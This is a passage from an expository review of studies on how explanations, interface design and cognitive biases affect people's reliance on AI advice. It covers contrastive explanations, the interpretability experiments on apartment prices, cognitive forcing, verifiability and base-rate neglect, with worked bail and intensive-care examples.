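In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested this with 628 American adults. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and abilities. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without AI help, then five more alone. Unaided people were right about 30% of the time, and the researchers set the AI to be right 71.4% of the time.

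Some participants saw one-sided explanations, which gave only reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the wrong answer a layperson would probably give. A separate model, trained on ordinary people's answers, predicted that wrong answer. The system then subtracted one choice's scores from the other's, much as in the bail example, and GPT-4 turned the differences into prose.

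| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help (adjusted for the first test) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |

Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with the one people were predicted to give taught them significantly more than one-sided explanations did. Using people's own first answers for the contrast had no significant advantage over one-sided explanations, which is odd if contrast works by addressing what a person thinks. The advantage of using the predicted answer rather than a random one was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues also report no loss of accuracy while people had the AI's help, but the benefit they found was in learning, which they measured minutes later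 on a task with nothing at stake.

*"Good" XAI Design*, by Wang, Liu and Goel (2025), seems to conflict with this. It found that contrastivity "may have overall negative effects", and that people valued comprehensibility most. A news post by AI-ALOE, an American research institute, reported that 87 people had responded to AI explanations in everyday scenarios and, less cautiously than the paper, that contrastive ones "often had negative effects". The post mistakenly credits the result to *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective*, which found that people don't readily accept explanations in daily life.

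The study was formative, meaning it was done early to guide a design, and it looked at members of the public in everyday situations. It gives us reason to doubt that contrast helps everyone, but it is only weak evidence about judges or doctors. Perhaps a contrast just adds more to read for someone who had no alternative in mind.

Contrastive explanation has a more basic problem in high-consequence decisions. Miller's 2023 paper describes it as a way of persuading people to accept a recommendation, because it gives only the evidence for the machine's answer and against the others. A doctor searching for alternative diagnoses needs to know what evidence might support them. Miller proposes showing the evidence for and against each option, often without a recommendation.

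The exercise study shows how contrastive explanations can fail when the AI is wrong. Whenever the AI made a mistake, both its choice and the alternative were wrong, so the explanation gave reasons for preferring one wrong answer to another. A judge who asks why a defendant was rated high rather than medium risk could have the same problem if the defendant is actually low risk.

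## Limited attention and memory

People take in only a few pieces of information at a time, can compare only a handful in their heads, and soon forget the details of earlier cases. Anything a designer adds to a doctor's screen, including an explanation, takes attention that she also needs for the patient and for what is already on the screen. An explanation can therefore make her decision worse even when it answers the question she has in mind.

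Suppose the alarm in the intensive-care unit comes with a bar chart of attributions for 17 vital signs, like those on the dashboard that Wang and colleagues built. The chart gives the doctor more information, but while hurrying through it she misses the crucial fact that the man's hands are too cold for the finger probe to work properly.

If people fail in this way, they need someone to select the inputs that bear on the decision. They also need related inputs to be grouped, so that a clinician, for example, can think about a patient's circulation as one thing instead of five numbers. The clinicians who tried the dashboard asked for systolic and diastolic blood pressure to be grouped. People also need a cue to whatever is unusual about the case, because a list of what usually matters will probably leave it out. Unwillingness to check advice is a separate problem, which can affect even someone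 who has enough attention to check it.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

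Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. The simplest version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version used eight features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. For both the two-feature and eight-feature versions, some people saw a "clear" model, with the multipliers on the screen, and others saw a black box, with only the prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions were the same in all four conditions for all but one apartment. A fifth group had no model.

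In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price estimate. The gap between their guess and the prediction measured how well they could simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the prediction measured how closely they followed it.

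The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. The last two apartments were designed to trigger this error. One of them had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or about $1.5 million. This apartment is fictional, so it has no true price, but people without a model valued it lower than people with one.

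People were best at predicting the output of the clear two-feature model. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did. In a less extreme case, a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, transparency made no significant difference to how closely people followed the model.

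Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that the conditions would differ on the traps, but not in which direction. Someone who understands a model might be better at catching its mistakes or more inclined to believe it. They did predict the direction for the second experiment, in which they recruited 750 new participants and cut the prices to a tenth in case New York prices had confused people. The result for the three-bathroom apartment was the same.

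Some of the other findings come from analyses without a preregistered hypothesis:

- Having a model made people more accurate on ordinary apartments and less accurate on the two-bathroom trap. A clear model made their estimates for that trap worse still. The researchers had registered a plan to examine accuracy, but they made no prediction and report these comparisons as post hoc.
- People reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference was not significant in the second experiment.
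- The clear eight-feature model did worst in both experiments. People were least able to simulate it, followed it least closely, and made the least accurate estimates of ordinary prices.

### Was it overload?

In the third experiment, the 1,000 participants instead priced all twelve apartments before they knew a model would be involved, then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. This let the researchers measure the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of the gap between it and their first estimate. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5.

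People gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the eight-feature black box. But this time those with the clear model corrected the traps about as well as everyone else. They had already looked at each apartment without distraction. The screen also showed them their own first estimate, whereas in the earlier experiments it had shown their guess at the model's prediction. They may therefore have started from a more sensible number.

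The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guess and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message in red that the trap apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. One trap was stranger than before, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,140,000, compared with $630,000 for an ordinary one-bathroom apartment of 540 square feet.

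Among people who did not see the message, those with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices on both traps. The message moved people's estimates further from the model's, and among those who saw it, the clear-model and black-box groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers had preregistered all these comparisons, again without predicting a direction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the effect to information overload. This fits the poor results of the clear eight-feature model, but it fits the traps less well. The clear model in the last experiment added little to read, only two multipliers and a constant. In the earlier experiments, the number of features had little effect on whether people caught the mistakes. The researchers also did not record where people looked.

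Perhaps the formula drew their attention to the bathrooms and away from the number of bedrooms, which it doesn't include. Or perhaps seeing the arithmetic made the price look justified. The message would help in any of these cases, because it told people what they had missed.

So the experiments are good evidence that people need a cue, but weaker evidence about why. They also tested only one kind of model, and only members of the public, who received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50 regardless of how good their estimates were.

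Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and so supply the cue automatically. This could work for an odd combination of recorded facts, such as a missed court date in an otherwise empty record. It would not detect a patient's cold hands unless somebody had recorded them. It might also flag most of the patients in an intensive-care unit, in which case doctors would soon learn to ignore it.

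The researchers also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this. Removing the workings altogether would be a mistake. The researchers could design the traps because they could read the multipliers and see that the model overvalued bathrooms. An auditor with a few hours could find such a flaw in the same way.

### What people do with the bars

The apartment experiments measured people's answers but not how they reached them. *CoAX* (2026) describes a study of people's reasoning in which twenty university students thought aloud while predicting an AI's output from five inputs, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Depending on the session, they had no explanation, bars showing how important each input was, or attributions, which also showed the direction in which each input pushed the output.

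| What people did | When | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the same few inputs in every case | With no explanation, or when an explanation confused them | The other inputs |
| Found the longest bars and recalled cases with similar values for those inputs | With importance bars | Inputs with short bars |
| Added up the influences on each side | With attributions, and sometimes with importance bars | Often the shorter bars, unless the result was close |
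| Looked for patterns in the bars alone | With importance bars | The values of the inputs |

Even with only five inputs, people ignore some of the information. Skipping the smaller bars is usually harmless, but ignoring the inputs' values is a mistake, because an input can be equally important at high and low values while pushing the output in opposite directions.

The researchers then built a cognitive model, a program meant to make the same choices and errors as a person. It stores earlier cases, and gives each one an activation *A* that falls with time:

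*A* = −λ ln(Δ*t*)

Here Δ*t* is the time since the person saw the case and λ is the rate of forgetting. The weight of an old case in a new decision, which the researchers call its similarity, also depends on how different the two cases are:

*S* = exp(−α*d* + *A*)

The distance between the cases is *d*, and α sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* increases. If *A* falls below a threshold, the person can't recall the case.

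Suppose a doctor has seen two earlier patients who resemble the present one equally, one of them two cases ago and the other ten cases ago. Their weights differ only because of time. With λ = 0.5, the weight is proportional to 1/√Δ*t*, so if each case takes the same time, the older case counts √(2/10), or about 0.45, times as much as the recent one. Most of the model's strategies compare the total weights of the remembered cases on each side. If the system flagged the recent patient as high risk but not the older one, the doctor would put the chance of a flag this time at 1/1.45, or 69%, even though her experience is evenly split.

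The researchers took the value of λ from earlier memory research instead of estimating it from their participants, so the 0.45 is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about doctors.

In a larger study, 335 people predicted the AI's outputs on three sets of data. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Data | Never saw explanations | Importance bars on screen | Attributions on screen | Attributions in training, then removed |
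|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 79.7 |
| Forest type | 58.0 | 61.7 | 94.7 | 56.6 |
| Wine quality | 61.3 | 65.4 | 83.8 | 66.7 |

The high scores with attributions on the screen are weak evidence that people learned how the AI uses the inputs, because they can usually work out the AI's output by adding up the bars. The last column is a better test of what people remember. On the forest data, people who had trained with attributions did no better afterwards than people who had never seen any.

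Simplifying a display can increase how much people have to remember. Importance bars show less information than attributions, but people did worse with them because they had to remember whether each input raised or lowered the model's output.

The cognitive model predicted individual answers better than three general-purpose machine-learning models. With attributions, its score corresponds to assigning a probability of roughly 73% to the answer each person chose, compared with 65% for the best machine-learning model. But the cognitive model has more adjustable parameters, and with attributions it did worse on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. It scored 25.7, compared with 21.3 for the best machine-learning model (lower is better). With importance bars or no explanation, it still did slightly better on this criterion.

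*CoAX* also reports a correlation of 0.988 between the average accuracy of simulated and real people. The simulated people were set up using the real people's answers, so this correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It makes the strategies plausible as a description of what people do, but it doesn't show that a display designed around them would improve decisions.

### Rules against weights

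If people have to remember an explanation, its form should matter. *Rules or Weights?* compares two forms that describe a whole model rather than a single case. People follow a decision tree from one threshold to the next, whereas with a list of weights they multiply each weight by its input and add up the results. The researchers first watched 24 students use both forms, then tested 340 people online with two datasets, one about wines and one about mushrooms.

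People predicted the AI's output less accurately when they had to remember its rules. With the decision tree on the screen, they were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, they were right 63.9% of the time for both. People who learned weights instead of rules were about as accurate from memory as with the weights in front of them.

Under the researchers' memory model, forgetting one fact probably does more harm when a person follows a decision tree than when she adds up weighted inputs. To follow a tree from memory, she must recall which input comes first, its threshold and where each branch leads, and then do the same at the next step. If she has an independent 90% chance of recalling each of six such facts, she completes the path only 53% of the time. If she forgets one of six weights, she can still use the other five, and her rough total may well fall on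 the correct side of the cutoff.

Neither weights nor rules were better overall. For wine, people who worked from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). For mushrooms, with the explanation on the screen, people did better with rules (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%), perhaps because the mushroom data contain more relationships that a weighted sum can't capture. Participants found it harder to change one input so that the AI's output would flip. For wine, 43.6% of these attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8% with rules, while for mushrooms there was no significant difference.

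The study also compared trees of two and three levels, and lists of three and six weights, and found no significant effect of complexity. This counts against a general rule that shorter explanations are better, at least for explanations that are already small.

The simulated users' average accuracy again correlated with that of real people, at 0.91 for predicting outputs and 0.72 for flipping them. But for the people who learned rules about mushrooms, a much simpler model that followed the tree with occasional random errors did better once the researchers accounted for its fewer parameters.

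On this evidence, a judge who can see the explanation at every hearing could use either form, depending on the instrument. If she has to remember how the instrument works, weights are probably the safer choice. But both studies dropped people who failed questions about how to read the display (165 in one and 300 in the other), and a court can't drop judges for the same reason.

### Looking at the advice instead of the schedule

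*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that an explanation can draw people's eyes away from the facts. The study tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shifts, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift has too many staff. Sixteen hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, wore eye-tracking glasses while they accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

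With explanations, people spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the advice, up from 18.8% without them, and 63.5% on the schedule, down from 71.2%. They accepted about as many suggestions (4.50 of six, compared with 4.44 without explanations), and their confidence hardly changed. Several said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice.

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced checking and reassured people without giving them evidence to weigh. That may be right, but some of the shift in gaze was bound to happen because the explanations added text to read, and people still spent most of their time on the schedule. The study measured how many suggestions people accepted but not how good the suggestions were, so it can't show that looking less at the schedule led to worse decisions. With 16 participants, it was also too small to reliably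 detect a small change in acceptance.

Three participants complained that even these short explanations gave too much information, and a few never noticed the explanations.

The same people had more trouble with forecasts of staffing needs, some of which showed uncertainty as a shaded band. They reliably picked out the days that needed action. But when Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days were the most or least uncertain, many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. A note on how to read the band did not fix this. Adding the band also lowered their confidence from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and some asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty.

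### The cost of a short explanation

Designers can respond to limited attention by cutting material from explanations. In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues proposed a way to measure the mental load of an explanation and to trade some accuracy for a lower load. But knowing how much accuracy was lost may not tell users what was left out.

For the bail score of 9, a designer who wants a shorter list of attributions could keep the three largest: the missed court date (+2.4), the pending case (+1.4) and the defendant's age (+1.2). They add up to 5, the same total as the full list, because the conviction (+0.5) and the job (−0.5) cancel out. But the short list omits the conviction, which is one of the two reasons he scored high rather than medium, and the job, which is the only item in his favour. For a man with the same record and no job, the same three items would add up to one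 point less than the full list.

Grouping factors can hide information in the same way. If a patient's systolic pressure adds 20 points to her risk and her diastolic pressure subtracts 15, a single bar for blood pressure shows +5, and the doctor may skip it. In the bail case, one bar for the defendant's court history would combine the missed date, the pending case and the conviction into +4.3. His age would then look minor, although a defence lawyer might want to argue about it.

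The designer of a short explanation has to choose which facts to keep. One rule is to keep those with the largest attributions, but a designer could also keep the most unusual facts, those the defendant can change, or those the law allows a judge to consider. Each rule gives a different short list for the same score. The judge could ask for the full list, but she has ten minutes for the hearing and no obvious reason to ask, because the short list makes sense.

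## The effort of checking the AI

A judge who has the full list of attributions and enough time to read it may still decide that reading it isn't worth the effort. Clearer explanations help people who can't check advice, but people who would rather not check it also need either a reason to do so or a very quick way to do it.

Experiments can hide this problem by making people study explanations they would otherwise skip. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes two online experiments about the fat content of meals, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one, 183 people had to predict the AI's answers, which forced them to pay attention to its explanations. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and those who saw explanations were free to ignore them.

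Some explanations showed four similar meals, while others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People preferred the similar meals when they had to predict the AI's answer, but preferred the lists when they made their own decisions. But when the AI was wrong, people making their own decisions got 63% of answers right with similar meals and 48% with lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists too demanding to check and accepted the AI's answer.

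In a smaller study, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, and their preferences resembled those in the prediction experiment. The researchers believe that thinking aloud made people reason harder. It may have done the same to the clinicians who thought aloud while using Wang and colleagues' dashboard.

### When a check is worth making

A simple inequality illustrates the choice, although nobody calculates it at a bedside. Checking pays when

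*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *c* is the chance that checking catches the mistake, *L* is the loss this avoids, and *k* is the effort of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches half of its mistakes, and each mistake that gets through is as bad for the doctor as losing 30 minutes. A check then saves her 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 minutes on average, so she will skip any check that takes longer.

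The patient may lose much more than the doctor does. If a mistake harms him as much as losing ten hours would, a check is worth up to 30 minutes of somebody's time. The doctor feels part of his loss, but probably not all of it. A judge's losses may also be lopsided, since only her mistaken releases become known. That gives her more reason to check a low score than a high one.

Checking is less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check is worth 18 seconds of the doctor's time, so the AI's few mistakes are likely to be missed. The doctor also has to guess how often the AI is wrong, and the inequality leaves out the chance that checking will lead her to reject good advice.

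### Mazes and money

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, whereas researchers had often blamed it on cognitive biases or misplaced trust. They propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a problem against the benefit of getting it right, though not always consciously. Explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task from scratch.

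Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five online studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. Participants had to find the true exit of each maze among four possible ones. The AI chose correctly 80% of the time, about as often as people did alone in pilot studies (83.5%). Its usual explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it had chosen. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

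| What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of maze (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50) | 340 | Without explanations, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighted paths reduced it in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | 340, half of them from the first study | Overreliance was higher with written directions, which were no better than having no explanation |
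| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | Overreliance fell to 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Payment per correct maze (1 cent or 50 cents) | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger payment |
| Price of an explanation, in credits | 76 | People gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in small ones |

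In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The offer for solving it with the explanation started at 50 credits, fell each time they chose it, and rose each time they refused it. After five choices, the difference between this offer and 100 showed how many credits they would give up for the explanation. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

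The first two studies don't clearly separate participants' willingness to check the AI from their ability to do so. Large mazes are harder as well as more tedious, and the researchers had removed any medium or large maze that all six people in a pre-test solved. Some participants may have accepted a wrong exit because they couldn't find the right one. Participants could also easily lose their place while following written directions across a large maze.

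The payment study is better evidence about willingness, since an extra 49 cents doesn't make anyone more able to solve a maze. But the highlighted path seems to have mattered more than the money. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated its effect in the same study at 2.47 on their statistical model's scale, compared with 0.93 for the larger payment. (These are not percentages.)

The 0% result is less impressive than it looks, because only 15 people saw the blue paths and each was given just three wrong answers. Also, a system that could detect where its path crossed a wall would not have recommended that path.

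The credits are also hard to interpret. People paid more for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in small ones, although the first study had found no clear reduction in overreliance in either size. They may have been paying to save effort, whether or not they made better decisions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their study used low-stakes maze puzzles, perfect explanations, and crowdworkers rather than doctors. They cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This request is sensible because one validation study spreads the effort of checking over every patient, but it can't show a doctor which particular alarms are wrong.

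### Answers that people can verify

If people skip checks that take too much effort, they need an explanation that makes checking the answer easier than redoing the task. A highlighted path through a maze does this, because following it is much quicker than searching the whole maze. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

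They compare the path to what computer scientists call a certificate, a proposed solution that is quick to check even if it was slow to find. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take exponentially longer as the network grows, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. A failed check can be less informative than a successful one. If the path goes through a wall, it gives you no reason to believe the AI, but another path may still lead to the same exit.

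Fok and Weld also compiled a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, including the maze studies and some tests of question answering. In all five, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. The other 24 include experiments on pretrial detention, reoffending and the treatment of sepsis. In 21 of these, people with AI help did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence did too, so the explanations may have added nothing.

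This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, so the table is weaker evidence than predictions made in advance would have been. The experiments also differed in many other ways, such as how much better the AI was than the people it advised.

A judge can't verify a prediction that a defendant will miss court, however well the bail score is explained, because it hasn't happened yet. But she can verify the facts behind the score. In the invented bail case, the clerk could look up the missed court date and might find that it is too old to count, which would lower the score to medium risk. The doctor can warm the patient's hand and take the oxygen reading again. In both cases, the attributions help by identifying which fact is worth a minute's effort to check. However, checking the facts won't reveal whether the system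 gives too much weight to a correct one.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind. They are right about mazes, where the quality of a path doesn't depend on how the AI found it. But if the attributions highlight the missed court date when the score came from the defendant's age, the judge will spend her minute checking the wrong fact.

Other professional tasks are more like the maze, because an explanation makes the AI's answer easier to check. A doctor can look at the spot on an X-ray where an AI system has marked a small fracture, or read the guideline sentence it quotes to support a recommended dose. Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which people can confirm the answer to a factual question by reading a passage from a trusted source.

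### Making people think first

Where checking can't be made cheap, designers can instead make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Hospitals already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for a similar purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people online:

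- People chose their own answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and explanation and could change their minds. This also guards against anchoring on the suggestion.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. Other groups had no AI, saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, or saw both along with its confidence when it was unsure.

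Overall, cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have decided better alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that forcing also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right. On their account, forcing works by making it harder to simply rely on the AI.

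People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This matters in a workplace, where staff can complain about a system or find ways around it, perhaps with good reason. If each alarm made a doctor wait 30 seconds, 60 alarms in a night would take up half an hour, mostly for alarms she could have dealt with at once. It would make more sense to use forcing only for decisions where a mistake does the most harm.

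Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people more if they were high in need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how motivated someone is to think hard. If the same is true of judges, a forcing step would least help defendants whose judge was least inclined to think hard about the score. The maze studies found only mixed evidence that this trait affects how people use explanations, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

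Later research has not settled which interventions work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices.

Showing explanations only on demand is a milder approach, but its effect depends on what the designer hides. The 2021 experiment hid both the AI's suggestion and its explanation behind a button, so people had to click it or work out an answer themselves. If the screen shows the suggestion and hides only the explanation, someone who doesn't want to check can accept the advice with even less effort than when both are shown.

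### Clinicians with an AI copilot

AICare, a system for doctors and nurses, shows its conclusions first and more detail on request. Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested it with 16 clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026). AICare estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman pregnant with more than one baby will give birth early. It plots this risk across the patient's visits and lists the inputs that mattered most. Clicking on an input adds its history to the chart. A language model also writes a summary with advice.

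Each clinician assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same kind of records. They rated their workload at 41.6 out of 100 with AICare and 47.5 without it, a significant difference. The reduction was about six points for both juniors and seniors, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as particularly pronounced among juniors, the only group in which it was significant on its own. The static summary had no interactive charts, so better charts might have reduced the workload without any AI.

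Junior and senior doctors appeared to use the system differently. Screen recordings showed that seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors. They also compared past trends with current readings more often. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors were testing the AI's reasoning, while juniors used the display to structure their own analysis. One junior doctor said he would look first at the overall risk curve to judge how the patient was likely to do.

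With AICare, the average time per case rose from 114 to 132 seconds for seniors and fell from 111 to 75 seconds for juniors. Neither change was significant, and the recordings covered only nine seniors and three juniors. Seniors plausibly spent the extra time on verification, but the study doesn't establish this.

Some mistakes were easy to catch. One chief physician objected that the written summary had flagged digestive disease when the data entry for it was zero. Checking a claim like this takes seconds if the record is on the same screen. But several clinicians found the risk chart messy or overwhelming once it showed several indicators. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing only the overall trend and the top three factors at first, and the rest on request or when the system detects something unusual. They did not test this against showing everything at once.

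The clinicians rated their confidence 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale with AICare, but they were not significantly more accurate. Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight of them, who got 29 of 40 cases right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. The seniors improved from 14 of 25 without AICare to 20 of 25 with it, while the juniors fell from 11 of 15 to 9 of 15. These numbers are too small to show that AICare helped the seniors or harmed the juniors.

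The lower workload may mean that AICare made checking easier, or that it led people to check less, which would be worrying in juniors who can't yet tell when the system is wrong. Zhu and colleagues warn that juniors may come to accept its output passively. They suggest adding cognitive forcing, which would probably bring back some of the effort the system had saved.

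## Neglect of base rates and reliance on resemblance

A doctor can take an alarm seriously, think hard about it and still get the odds badly wrong. One reason is representativeness, or judging how likely something is by how closely the case resembles a typical example. The man in intensive care looks like a patient going into shock, so shock seems likely, whether one patient in five on the unit develops it or one in a hundred. Another reason is availability, or judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A judge who released a man who later killed someone will remember him for the rest of her career, but she has probably forgotten the hundreds who came back to court on the right day.

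Both shortcuts can make rare outcomes seem more likely than they are. A close resemblance feels just as convincing when the outcome is rare, and rare disasters are the ones people remember. (A rare condition that the doctor has never seen may have the opposite problem, because nothing about it comes to mind.)

Base-rate neglect is the error of giving too little weight to how common an outcome is in general when judging a particular case. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) cites Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 studies of prediction as a classic demonstration. In medicine, a common form of the error is to confuse the probability that someone with a disease tests positive with the probability that someone who tests positive has the disease. Casscells and colleagues demonstrated this in 1978, and Eddy described it among physicians in 1982.

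Researchers still dispute how general the neglect is. Koehler contested its universality in 1996, and most demonstrations use low base rates. People also make an opposite mistake, called conservatism, in which they move too little from the base rate when given strong new evidence.

### Counting the false alarms

Breast cancer screening shows how much the base rate matters. In an example from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 1% of the women have cancer. The test flags 80% of the women with cancer (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). The second column of the table applies the same arithmetic to an invented bail instrument, which flags defendants who might commit a violent offence if released.

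| | Screening | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have cancer, or would offend | 10 (1%) | 50 (5%) |
| Rightly flagged | 8 (80% of 10) | 30 (60% of 50) |
| Wrongly flagged | 99 (10% of 990) | 190 (20% of 950) |
| All flagged | 107 | 220 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 13.6% |

Bayes' rule gives the last row directly:

P(outcome | flag) = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)]

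Here *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. Someone who neglects the base rate might conclude from the 80% that a flagged woman probably has cancer.

Both flags have some use. A defendant flagged at the bail hearing has a 13.6% risk of committing a violent offence, nearly three times the average of 5%. But if the judge detained everyone who was flagged, she would jail 190 people who would not have committed a violent offence to stop 30 who would. She would also release 20 unflagged defendants who would go on to commit one.

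A positive result from the same test is stronger evidence of cancer where cancer is more common. If the test's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a clinic where 20% of the women have cancer, it would correctly flag 160 women and wrongly flag 80, so 67% of its flags would be right. A doctor who works in both the clinic and the screening programme would need to interpret identical results differently.

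Researchers have proposed that stating the problem in counts of people, or "natural frequencies", may reduce base-rate neglect, though people still have to do some arithmetic. According to von Felten and colleagues, icon arrays, which show a crowd of small figures with some coloured, have reduced the neglect in medical decisions.

A doctor who remembers 18 patients saved by an alarm also needs to know how often it sounded, including the false alarms. Suppose it sounded 24 times and was right 18 times, while another alarm sounded eight times and was right six times. Both were right 75% of the time, but in experiments on learning, people tend to judge the more frequent signal as the better predictor. Shavit proposes that this is a second kind of base-rate neglect, in which people fail to allow for how often the signal occurs. That theory is untested, but the effect has been known since around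 1980.

These errors suggest that people need the base rate, preferably among similar cases. Clinicians asked Wang and colleagues for this narrower rate. Shock may be rare across a hospital but common two days after bowel surgery. People also need to see cases with competing outcomes. The man's low blood pressure is evidence for shock over dehydration only if it is more common in shock than in dehydration, and a doctor can't judge that from shock cases alone.

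### Similar in what way?

Prototypes are meant to supply the comparison. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes two ways to find them. A designer can select a small set of cases that represents the whole dataset, or retrieve the past case nearest to the current one. Either method needs a measure of distance, such as

*d* = √[Σ *wᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²]

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the values of input *i* in the two cases and *wᵢ* is the weight on that input.

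The choice of weights can change which earlier patient the display shows the doctor. Her patient has a systolic pressure of 88 and an oxygen saturation of 87%. Suppose patient A had 90 and 97% and stayed stable, while patient B had 100 and 88% and went into shock. With equal weights on the raw numbers, A is nearer (10.2 against 12.0), so the display would show the patient who stayed stable. But ten points of oxygen saturation are a much bigger difference than ten points of blood pressure. If the designer divides each difference by a typical spread, say 4 for oxygen and 20 for pressure, B is much nearer (0.65 against 2.5), and the display would show the patient who went into shock.

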